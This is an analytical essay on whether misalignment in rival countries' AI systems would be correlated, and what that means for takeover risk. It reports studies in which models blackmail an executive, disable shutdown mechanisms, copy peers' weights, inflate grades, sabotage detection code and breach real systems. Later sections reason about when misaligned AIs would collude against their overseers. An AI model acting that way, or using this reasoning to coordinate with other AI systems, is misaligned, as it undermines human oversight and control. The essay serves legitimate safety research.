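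The experiment used small models trained only in English, with one training run per condition. Their post-training lacked the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, in which a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Even so, the experiment makes shared web text a plausible common cause, and it shows that one developer could easily avoid it. A supplement of about 1% reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. If an American developer added such documents and a Chinese one did not, their models would differ even though both were trained on the same web text.

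The timing results also matter for distillation. Tice and colleagues found that the synthetic documents changed a model's choices most when they came late in pretraining. In one variant they added only 500 million tokens at the end, about 0.09% of everything the model had read, and saw a large effect before post-training. If each of Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges ran to 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 17 billion tokens, or roughly 0.09% of a training set of 20 trillion. Such a small share could still shape a model's conduct if the text concerned conduct, but Moonshot's alleged requests were mostly about code and computer use.

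### Training that rewards cheating

Developers in rival countries use reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For example, a model that is learning to program gets a reward when its code passes tests. It may find that it can pass by ending the program early with a success signal or by rewriting the tests, and training then reinforces the cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking. It happens because the check measures the real goal imperfectly, so it can arise wherever developers use a similar check.

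Cheating on tests would not by itself threaten a government, but learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where it could use them. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

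Some evidence also suggests that the same flawed training data can misalign both American and Chinese models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The same training had a similar but weaker effect on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Tice and colleagues tried and failed to protect their models against this effect with stories about well-behaved AI.

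Distillation could give models from rival countries the same flaw by exposing them to similar training tasks. Anthropic says that some distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. If those tasks had faulty tests, a Chinese model trained on them could learn to exploit the same kind of loophole as an American model trained on similar tasks.

Yet a small change in training can keep cheating from leading to wider misalignment. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. Two developers with equally faulty tests could therefore get quite different models if only one added such a sentence to its instructions. Anthropic published this remedy, so a rival could copy that too.

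Hubinger's argument also has some statistical support. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of different sizes on different samples of the same data and found that, beyond a certain size, larger networks disagreed with one another less. If language models behave the same way, chance differences between training runs will matter less as models grow. But the classifiers were tested on pictures much like their training data, whereas a chance to take power would be unlike almost anything in a model's training.

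### AI systems that build their successors

AI systems already help make other AI systems. In the study by Tice and colleagues, for example, six models, including one each from OpenAI and Google, wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents, and Claude wrote the test questions. As AI systems take over more of this work, their flaws could reach later models through the data they write, the answers they grade or the code they produce. This could happen by accident, or a misaligned system could do it on purpose, as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI sets out to make its successor loyal to itself.

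AI systems that help build their successors could pass on their flaws. A Chinese developer's internal systems would help build the next Chinese models, but not Californian ones. This process could preserve similarities between the two countries' systems for many generations, but it could also preserve differences. It would link the two countries' systems only where both countries used the same assistant, through a purchase, a published model or distillation. A state worried about sabotage would have good reason to forbid such sharing in its most sensitive projects.

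### What a common cause does to the odds

A hypothetical example shows how much a common cause matters. Five AI systems each have a 20% chance of being misaligned, a figure chosen for illustration and not as an estimate of real risk. If the systems are independent, all five are misaligned with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%, and none is misaligned with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Now suppose there is a 15% chance that all five share a flaw. If the flaw exists, each system is misaligned with probability 90%. To keep each system's overall chance at 20%, the probability when there is no shared flaw must be about 7.6%. In general, let *p* be each system's overall chance of being misaligned, *s* the chance that the shared flaw exists, and *a* and *b* the chance that a system is misaligned with the flaw and without it. For *n* systems:

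*b* = (*p* − *sa*) / (1 − *s*)

P(all misaligned) = *s* × *a*^*n* + (1 − *s*) × *b*^*n*

P(none misaligned) = *s* × (1 − *a*)^*n* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)^*n*

With these numbers, the probability that all five systems are misaligned is about 8.9%, nearly 280 times what it would be if they were independent. The probability that none is misaligned also rises, to about 57%. Correlation makes both extremes more likely, but on average one of the five systems is still misaligned.

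Suppose instead that three of the systems are American and two are Chinese, and that each country has its own possible flaw, which exists with probability 15%, independently of the other country's. The formula then applies to each country separately. All three American systems are misaligned with probability 11.0% and both Chinese ones with probability 12.6%, so all five are misaligned with probability 11.0% × 12.6%, or about 1.4%.

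| Outcome | Independent | One flaw shared by all | Separate flaw in each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five misaligned | 0.032% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| None misaligned | 33% | 57% | 49% |
| One country's systems all misaligned, the other's all aligned | 2.6% | 0.5% | 16% |

The last row shows the outcome where the scaling objection holds most clearly, because one country loses control of all its systems while all of the other country's systems are aligned. This outcome is about 30 times more likely with separate causes than with a single shared cause.

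The truth probably lies between the last two columns, since the countries share some causes and not others. In this example, the chance of a complete joint failure is roughly 0.59 (0.9^5) times the chance that both countries have the flaw. The chance that both have it is 15% if the flaw is always shared and 2.25% if the two flaws are unrelated. If partly shared causes raised that chance to 8%, the chance of a complete joint failure would be nearly 5%.

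If AI systems become misaligned independently, finding one misaligned system leaves the chance that any other given system is misaligned at 20%. If the systems can share a flaw, the same discovery raises that chance to about 63%. The correlation that makes a joint failure more likely would therefore also make an early discovery in one country a useful warning to the other, provided the first country was willing to admit it.

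## What tests of American and Chinese models side by side show

Anyone with access to American and Chinese models can partly measure how strongly their misalignment is correlated by giving them the same tests. Since 2025 several groups have done this, with tests ranging from exam questions to simulated workplaces where a model could lie or sabotage.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models guessing among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed about 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed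 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This seems to support Hubinger's expectation that the leading systems will be very similar, but there are two reasons for caution. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random guessing is a weak baseline. Exam sets also contain some questions whose official answer is wrong. Two excellent models will both answer such a question correctly and be marked wrong, which counts as a shared error. Excellent models make few real mistakes, so these questions could make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

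Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer uses a model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Correlation made unanimous rejection far more common, as it did unanimous results in the earlier example of five AI systems. Some of this agreement may have been correct, since every employer should reject a weak applicant. The 20 models came from four American companies and France's Mistral, so the simulation does not show whether adding Chinese models would have made unanimous rejection less common.

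Shared errors also make AI models worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of less accurate models, it scored them too high because it accepted wrong answers that it also gave. A government that used its own model to inspect a rival's could miss a flaw that both models share.

### Chinese models with American values

Two models that make the same mistakes in chemistry could still give different answers to moral questions. The Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, which could make their answers differ from those of American models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from each country two questionnaires that people in both countries had also answered. One covers moral concerns such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority. The other, part of the World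 Values Survey, asks how far 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, can be justified.

All of the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values questions, their average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was a Chinese national, made little difference. Five of the models refused to answer some of the World Values questions. The questionnaire on moral concerns is weaker evidence, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

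By the Chinese government's standard, these American leanings are a mild flaw that both countries' models share and nobody in Beijing intended. They probably come from the causes already described, such as common web text and distillation. But giving a certain answer to a questionnaire is very different from pursuing an aim. The study also left out the survey's questions about security and political regimes, some of which had no Chinese responses to compare. Chinese developers have the most reason to make their models differ on those subjects, as DeepSeek's alleged requests for politically safe answers suggest. If the two countries' models are most alike where nobody has tried to make them differ, their shared flaws are probably ones that neither country is looking for.

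### Thirty-seven kinds of conduct

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested conduct more directly, by putting 24 models through 904 scenarios in which behaving well had some drawback. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions his experience at a start-up accelerator to get the model to withdraw its criticism. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours, from flattery to long-term sabotage, and Claude Opus 4.5 marked each response from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). On a sample of 50 scenarios, its marks correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters, although the two often gave different reasons for marking a response down.

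The study included 15 American models, six Chinese and three French. Averaging the published scores by country, and by whether Petrova and Burden count the model as open, gives the following:

| Group | Models | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, closed | 11 | 4.07 | 3.59–4.66 |
| American, open | 4 | 3.53 | 3.32–3.82 |
| Chinese, open | 6 | 3.58 | 3.31–3.81 |
| French (Mistral), open | 3 | 3.04 | 2.92–3.16 |

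American models did better overall, but the advantage disappears among open models. The best American open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, scored 3.82, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 3.81. Conduct seems to depend less on the developer's country than on how capable the model is and how much its developer invests in alignment. Among the 19 models with a published score for general capability, capability accounted for about half of the variation in conduct.

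Petrova and Burden also found what they call a general alignment factor. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, so that a single underlying score explained 60% of the variation. This correlation is between behaviours, so a model that flatters its users is also more likely to deceive them. It is not evidence that models from different countries go wrong together. If all 24 models had the same flaws to the same degree, there would be no differences for such a factor to explain. The factor is useful to governments because minor misconduct in a system may be a sign of something worse. The exception was resistance to shutdown, which was almost unrelated to the other behaviours, so training that improves a model's general conduct might not affect it.

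The models differed most on some of the behaviours that matter most for a takeover. On strategic deception and on long-term sabotage, the gap between the best and worst models was more than 3.6 points, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 4. They all scored fairly well on accepting correction and shutdown, with an average of 4.24 and a gap of 0.80. They also shared a weakness in resisting users who tried to trick them into misbehaving, which was the lowest score for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. If the same tricks work on models from several countries, a person or an AI system that discovered one could use it against many governments, including some whose systems have no misaligned aims.

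Average scores do not show whether two models fail in the same situations. Kimi K2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 each fell short of a passing mark in about 33% of the scenarios. They might have fallen short in exactly the same ones, in which case both failed 33% of the time, or in entirely different ones, in which case they never failed together. If their failures were independent, both would have failed in about 11%. In general, if one model fails in a share *p* of scenarios and another in a share *q*, the share in which both fail lies between

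max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*)

This overlap matters more for the many-states reply than either average does. Petrova and Burden released the score for every scenario, so other researchers could measure the overlap.

### When the instructions supply the goal

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a staged workplace. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 did so in 80%, and China's DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

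The developer's country was a poor guide to how a model would behave. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost identically, although one is Chinese and the other American. GPT-4.1 differed much more from o3, another OpenAI model. o3 made the threat in only 9% of runs, in a version of the test adapted because it often misunderstood the original.

Such similar rates could come from something the models share, or from the scenario. Google DeepMind researchers found that earlier results of this kind were largely due to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal, as Kahn reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Without such language the misconduct almost disappeared, and the researchers noted that businesses almost never use it. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for models that secretly work against the people overseeing them, gives similar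 evidence from both countries. When the prompt contained an explicit long-term goal, the rate of scheming rose sharply in every model:

| Model | Developer | Scheming rate with an explicit long-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 74% |

The tests also found some scheming with no such goal in the prompt. Still, these models mostly shared a readiness to break rules for whatever goal the prompt gave them, which is different from sharing a goal. If DeepSeek-R1 makes a threat to protect American competitiveness, that hardly suggests it shares a lasting goal with GPT-4.1. Each run starts afresh and lasts for one task. Evidence of a lasting goal would have to show a model pursuing it across unrelated tasks, over time, and without a prompt that suggests it.

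The DeepMind result is more reassuring about business use than about military use. A business rarely tells its assistant that one goal matters above everything else, but a defence ministry might well give a similar instruction to a system that helps run a war. If several governments did so, their systems might all become more willing to deceive their overseers, even if their training shared no flaw beyond a general readiness to respond to such instructions in this way.

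It is also unclear how well behavior in staged scenarios predicts behavior elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Claude Opus 4 made its threat in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual to look safe, or it may treat the scenario as fiction and play the villain. The published rates could therefore be too low or too high, and models from different countries may differ in how often they recognize tests.

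### Protecting another model

Yujin Potter and colleagues came closer to testing what the many-states reply depends on, which is AI systems siding with one another against people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), they gave a model a routine task that would lead to the shutdown of a second model, the "peer". For example, the model had to grade the peer's work, knowing that a low grade would retire it, or clear files from a server that held the peer's weights. The prompt contained no instruction to protect the peer. The model learned only how well the two had worked together, from company files or a memory summary.

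All eight models protected the peer in at least some runs. Three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.7) and five were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). The models inflated grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to other servers, or behaved properly only when they expected someone to be watching. With a friendly peer, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97%. GLM-4.7 mostly gave misleading grades, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened, study finds*. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical, and sometimes asked that the peer be allowed to appeal. An overseer can deal with an open refusal much more easily than a falsified grade,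 so the models' shared tendency would not have the same consequences in every country.

The presence of a peer also made some models more likely to protect themselves. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same effect in a separate experiment, where the rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Yang also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Of the four models, some overrode the shutdown, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied.

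The objection about goal-laden prompts has less force here. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task or any goal. But a prompt can suggest a story in other ways, and a file describing a trusted partnership, placed next to an order to delete the partner, is an obvious cue for a story about loyalty. The experiment's fictional company is also called OpenBrain, the name of the leading developer in *AI 2027*, so a model trained on that scenario might have taken the name as a hint. In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the team describes "peer-preservation" as a label for the behaviour, not a claim about genuine intent.

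An independent team later repeated the main experiments with five of the models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In most scenarios, the models again protected friendlier peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their original set-up, their results also differed from those they had published, possibly because Google had updated the model. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect the peer more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Models from both countries therefore show the tendency, but how strongly any one model shows it varies.

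The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a bad review. The four models tested this way protected the human about as strongly as the AI. This matters for the many-states reply because models loyal to other AI systems as a group should have protected the AI more. They seem more generally reluctant to help remove a colleague, perhaps because of human writing they learned from or safety training that discourages harm. This behavior is still misaligned, because the model deceives its user. But a system with that reluctance might also hesitate to harm the people a takeover would have to remove.

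These experiments did not compare how a model treats peers from its own developer with how it treats peers from a rival. The peer worked at the same fictional company as the model, and the experiments varied how cooperative it had been. The results suggest that relations between the two models matter, since all of the models protected trusted partners more than uncooperative ones. A Chinese command system and its American counterpart would have no record of working together, and each would probably have been told that the other was an enemy. But the first seven models the team tested all gave some protection to peers with a record of bad cooperation, so hostility might weaken the tendency to protect peers without removing it. Someone could easily settle this by running the same scenarios with peers labelled as foreign, or as belonging to a hostile army.

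Press reports of such experiments usually quote the highest rates. The 99.7% rate applies to one model, one kind of misconduct and the friendliest peer. Researchers build these scenarios to find misconduct, and they have more reason to publish one that produces it than one in which every model behaves well. Eight models tested on a scenario chosen for this reason are all likely to look worse, and more alike, than they would on a random sample of ordinary tasks.

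### Break-ins with a common contractor

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had entered real organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found the cases when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests, had left the machines online.

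Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model similarly breached an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta blamed a configuration error by the same contractor, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it. That case is separate from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Irregular said none of the cases involving its clients was a sophisticated cyber action or an escape from a secure test environment.

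Models from three rival companies broke into real systems in much the same way, but this is limited evidence of correlation because much of the similarity came from the tests. The same contractor gave the models targets to attack and left an internet connection open by mistake. At least in Anthropic's case, the models also had false information about where they were. A model that treats a real server as part of an exercise has made a dangerous error, but it may have no aim that its developer would reject. All three developers are American, and the nearest Chinese parallel, Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment, involved no attack on another company.

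The contractor does matter if several American developers rely on it to test their models, because a weakness in its methods could let the same flaw through in all those models. Chinese developers that use other testers would not be exposed to that weakness. A shared tester would therefore make failures more correlated within the United States, but not between the United States and China. Like the separate national flaws in the earlier example, this would favour the scaling objection.

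### One test, very different rates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models more directly, although by accident. It was one of two testing organisations that reported further cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had been running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which took place in ten of the runs:

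| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. He refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI concludes that it did so to complete the challenge, which again suggests that the goal came from the task.

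If the two models had the same underlying rate and every run were independent, a gap as wide as nine in 43 against one in 35 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent publicly offered to work with others on the challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the nine runs may therefore stem from a single episode. In some runs, a mistake in the challenge's instructions also led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. If more of those runs involved Mythos 5, that would explain part of the gap, though AISI found that some agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed.

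AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier models will all misbehave together. Nearly all of the misconduct in this test came from one company's model, although Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, use similar methods and train on much of the same web text.

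## Whether AIs with the same flaw would want the same outcome

Most of the misconduct in these tests served a goal that came from the prompt or the task. A system with a lasting goal of its own could be more dangerous, but it would not necessarily help a system abroad that had the same flaw. "Correlated misalignment" could mean that two systems are both misaligned, that they have the same kind of goal, or that they want the same state of the world. Two systems can have the same kind of goal and still want different outcomes, just as two passengers can each want the same window seat for themselves.

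Two AI systems can have the same kind of goal and still want different outcomes. Let *f*(*i*, *w*) be the value of the state of the world *w* under a goal held by system *i*. Systems A and B have the same kind of goal if they use the same *f*, and they want the same outcome if *f*(A, *w*) and *f*(B, *w*) rank all states of the world in the same order. Sharing an impersonal goal guarantees the same ranking because *f* does not depend on who holds the goal. The rankings can differ if the goal is indexical. For example, if *f* measures only how long *i* keeps running, a world where A survives and B is deleted is among the best for A and the worst for B. Systems that want the same outcome are natural partners because each would help the other without any promise in return.

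### One pair of systems, four possible goals

Suppose two hostile states each rely on a misaligned AI system to help run their armed forces. System A, in the first state, discovers that System B is about to seize control of the second state. A can help B, keep quiet or warn its own commanders.

If A and B both want as much computing power as possible used to prove mathematical theorems, A would not care which of them ends up in charge. It would help B, and would even accept its own deletion if that made B more likely to succeed. They might still disagree about tactics, such as whether to act now or wait. They might also have slightly different ideas of what counts as a theorem. If A cared only about difficult proofs and B about any proof, they would agree until humans could no longer stop them, and then want the same servers for different work. A would also need some way to tell that B had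 this goal.

Now suppose that each system wants to keep itself running. Both would like their human overseers to lose the power to switch them off, and both would be worse off after a nuclear war that destroyed their data centres. But A does not value B's survival in itself, and if B took over the second state, it would control weapons that could destroy A's servers. A could remove that threat by warning its commanders, and show them that it was too useful to replace. Its choice would depend on whether B or its own government was more likely to switch it off. If its government planned to replace it next week, A might prefer to risk letting B take over.

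If A wanted a high score on its own tasks, it would have even less reason to help B. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AI systems that care about high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that training scores together. The essay calls actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing "terminal allies". Such a system's only terminal allies are the other actions in its own episode. These would not include B's actions, which a different developer scores in a different country. If A's job is to detect foreign attacks and B's is to carry them out undetected, A gets a high score for reporting B, and each system's success lowers the other's score.

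Redwood Research expects that a score-seeking system would probably report even a copy of itself, if humans could recognise the misconduct and reward the report. B might still persuade A to keep quiet by promising it a high score after the takeover. Both systems would also like to control how humans score them, but A could do this by tampering with its own government's computers, so it would not need B to succeed. Its government might also be able to satisfy it with few resources, and *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers do this as long as they have not caught the AI behaving dangerously. A score-seeker becomes more dangerous if it treats its whole deployment as one long episode, because it then has time to plan a takeover and benefit from it.

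The last possibility is a distorted loyalty. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists, as one possible AI goal, an unintended version of what the developers wrote down or had in mind. Each system might have learned to protect its country at any cost, even against leaders who wanted to make concessions. Both would then want to take power from their own governments, but each would see the other's success as a disaster. A would warn its commanders about B, or use the emergency to push them aside. Both states could lose control of their armed forces to AI and be closer to war with each other than before. The forecast leaves open whether a misaligned AI would still think of its goal in terms of its developers' instructions.

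In all four cases, both systems are misaligned and have the same kind of goal, but A would reliably help B only in the case of the theorems.

### Hubinger's reasons for expecting the same goal

When Hubinger set out his forecast in 2020, Shah asked him why misaligned systems would have similar goals. The simplest of Hubinger's four reasons was that developers will make many copies of one system, and copies have the same goals. This does not apply to rival countries unless they run the same weights. Even then, the copies could have different aims in practice. If the model had a distorted loyalty to "my government", for example, the two countries' copies would serve opposing governments.

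He also expected misaligned AI systems to help build their successors and pass on their goals. As with other inherited flaws, this would link the two countries' systems only if the same assistant had helped build both. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that a misaligned system could do this well even in its own country. The developer failed to give the system the intended goals, and the system would have to succeed at the same task with its successor, in secret and with less feedback. It may also not have worked out what it values. One solution would be to make the successor loyal to the system itself, but if systems in both countries did this, their successors would be loyal to different systems.

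Hubinger's third reason was that fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's existing misaligned goals. This too requires a common starting point. If two armies adapt the same base model, a goal from its original training could survive in both versions, but fine-tuning has no common goal to preserve when the base models differ. Some evidence suggests that each developer's models resemble one another more than they resemble a competitor's. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models in situations where two values conflicted and found that models from the same company generally favoured similar values. All the Claude models, for example, gave high priority to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. The pattern was weaker for some other values, such as social equity. These results come from the scenarios where the models disagreed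 most, so they probably exaggerate how different the companies' models are overall.

His remaining reason is the only one that clearly still applies when AIs are trained separately. He argued that similar training tends to produce similar proxies, meaning goals that earned high scores in training but differ from what the developer intended. Training may favour some proxies because they are simpler, or because a network can act on them faster. If so, two developers with no contact could produce AIs with the same wrong goal.

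Experiments with agents trained on simple video games give this idea mixed support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent whose task was to open chests with keys learned to value collecting the keys. The agents in these experiments consistently learned a wrong goal, even when the researchers changed the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied a maze game in which an agent could identify its target by colour or shape. In that game, however, changing the random seed alone could change which one the agent followed, and the usual preference for colour came partly from how the game encoded colours as numbers.

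The difference may lie in how strongly the training favoured one proxy. An agent that needs keys to open chests has a strong reason to collect them. Colour and shape, however, were equally good guides to the target, so small technical details could determine which one the agent learned to follow. Small differences between two developers' data can also matter. In a third game, the coin the agent was meant to collect was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

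A simple formula shows what is at stake. If training produces goal *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and two misaligned systems get their goals independently, the chance that they get the same one is

P(same goal) = Σ *pᵢ*²

If two AIs are each equally likely to end up with any of ten goals, the chance that their goals match is 10%. If training produces one goal 70% of the time and six others 5% of the time each, the chance is about 51%. Redwood Research thinks a match is unlikely if the goals come from a wide range, all compatible with good performance in training. It also suggests that developers could make a match less likely by deliberately changing major parts of the training between generations of a model. Rival countries might reduce the chance without trying to, because they train on different data.

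### Evidence that models' values are converging

Language models seem to develop more similar preferences as they become more capable. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The more capable two models were, the more similar their values tended to be, even across model families. The researchers suspect that the cause is overlapping pretraining data, which would affect American and Chinese models alike.

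But two models could get a high similarity score and still be in conflict. Some of the 500 outcomes concern the model itself, including its own survival and power. If each model strongly prefers that it keep running itself, the comparison counts this as agreement. In the notation above, the comparison measures whether two models have the same *f*. Models with the same *f* want the same outcome only where the outcomes do not refer to the model answering. A better test would name the systems and ask both models whether A or B should survive.

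The values in the study included both types. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which is an indexical preference. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones and would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. These preferences are impersonal, so a Chinese model could share them. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which could give systems in both countries a reason to resist retraining. However, larger models were also generally strongly averse to gaining power by force, though some capable models were not. If the values of frontier models are converging, a shared aversion to gaining power by force could make them less willing to join a takeover.

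### Whether the shared goal would be indexical

Hubinger's argument about proxies works best for simple goals that fit almost any training process, such as getting a high score or remaining in use. Such goals would also naturally refer to the AI that holds them. Training in one country rewards a model for its own score, so there is no reason to expect it to make the model care about a foreign model's score. The pressures most likely to produce the same misaligned goal in rival countries may therefore be the ones that produce goals the systems would compete over. Redwood Research says it is "basically ruled out" that an AI's successors will share its goals by default if its preferences are self-regarding. This applies at least as strongly to foreign systems.

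Redwood Research expects many misaligned systems to be either self-regarding or unsure what they value. It argues that a system unsure of its own values would be even less sure that others shared them. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's essay objects that an AI could be unsure of its values and still expect other misaligned systems to reach the same conclusions as it would after reflection.

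The safety researcher Alex Meinke gives two reasons to think that AI goals might be less indexical than this. The first comes from Anthropic's reward-hacking study, in which a model that had learned to cheat then sabotaged software for detecting cheating. The sabotage would not raise the model's own score, so Meinke takes it as mild evidence that the model wanted future instances of itself to get reward too. The second is that developers now train agents to delegate parts of a task to copies of themselves, which rewards each copy for treating the others' success as its own. Meinke accepts that training agents against one another would have the opposite effect, but thinks it is currently much less common.

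Both reasons concern a model's attitude to other instances of itself. A Chinese model that identified with all its copies would cooperate better with them, but it could still regard an American model as an outsider. Military training might also use more contests between opposing agents than commercial training does, which would make military systems, the ones that matter most here, more indexical than those Meinke describes.

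### Shah's objection and the case of identical copies

Hubinger predicted that AI systems would cooperate easily because they would be so similar in structure. Shah replied that the same reasoning would apply to humans, who are also very similar in structure yet fight wars and fail to reach bargains that would benefit everyone. He added that even two identical systems could come into conflict if their preferences were indexical, meaning defined relative to the system that holds them.

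Hubinger agreed that AI systems would have some indexical preferences, at least when serving people who had such preferences, but he expected the systems to be much more alike than humans are. He also thought that copies of one system could cooperate quite effectively despite these preferences. He did not explain how, but one way is for each copy to expect the other to reason as it does.

Suppose that two copies, one in each state, must each decide whether to shield the other from discovery or expose it. If both shield, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both expose, each gets 1. If only one exposes the other, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Exposing the other copy pays more whatever the other one does. But suppose each copy believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*. It then expects 3*q* from shielding and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from exposing, so shielding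 looks better when

3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, or *q* > 5/7 (about 71%)

Exact copies with the same information might well reach that level. Copies in rival armies would have different instructions, memories and secrets, and each would know this. The argument also treats A's choice as evidence of what B will do, even though it has no effect on B. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way, and Redwood Research describes the assumptions behind a related form of cooperation as controversial.

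Copies might avoid the problem if they have a broad idea of what "I" means. A system that wants its *weights* to survive, and doesn't care which machine they run on, would count a copy's success abroad as its own. For copies, that indexical goal would work almost exactly like an impersonal one. It would not for an American and a Chinese system from separate training runs, which Shah's objection affects most. Those two systems would be competitors, though they could still strike a bargain.

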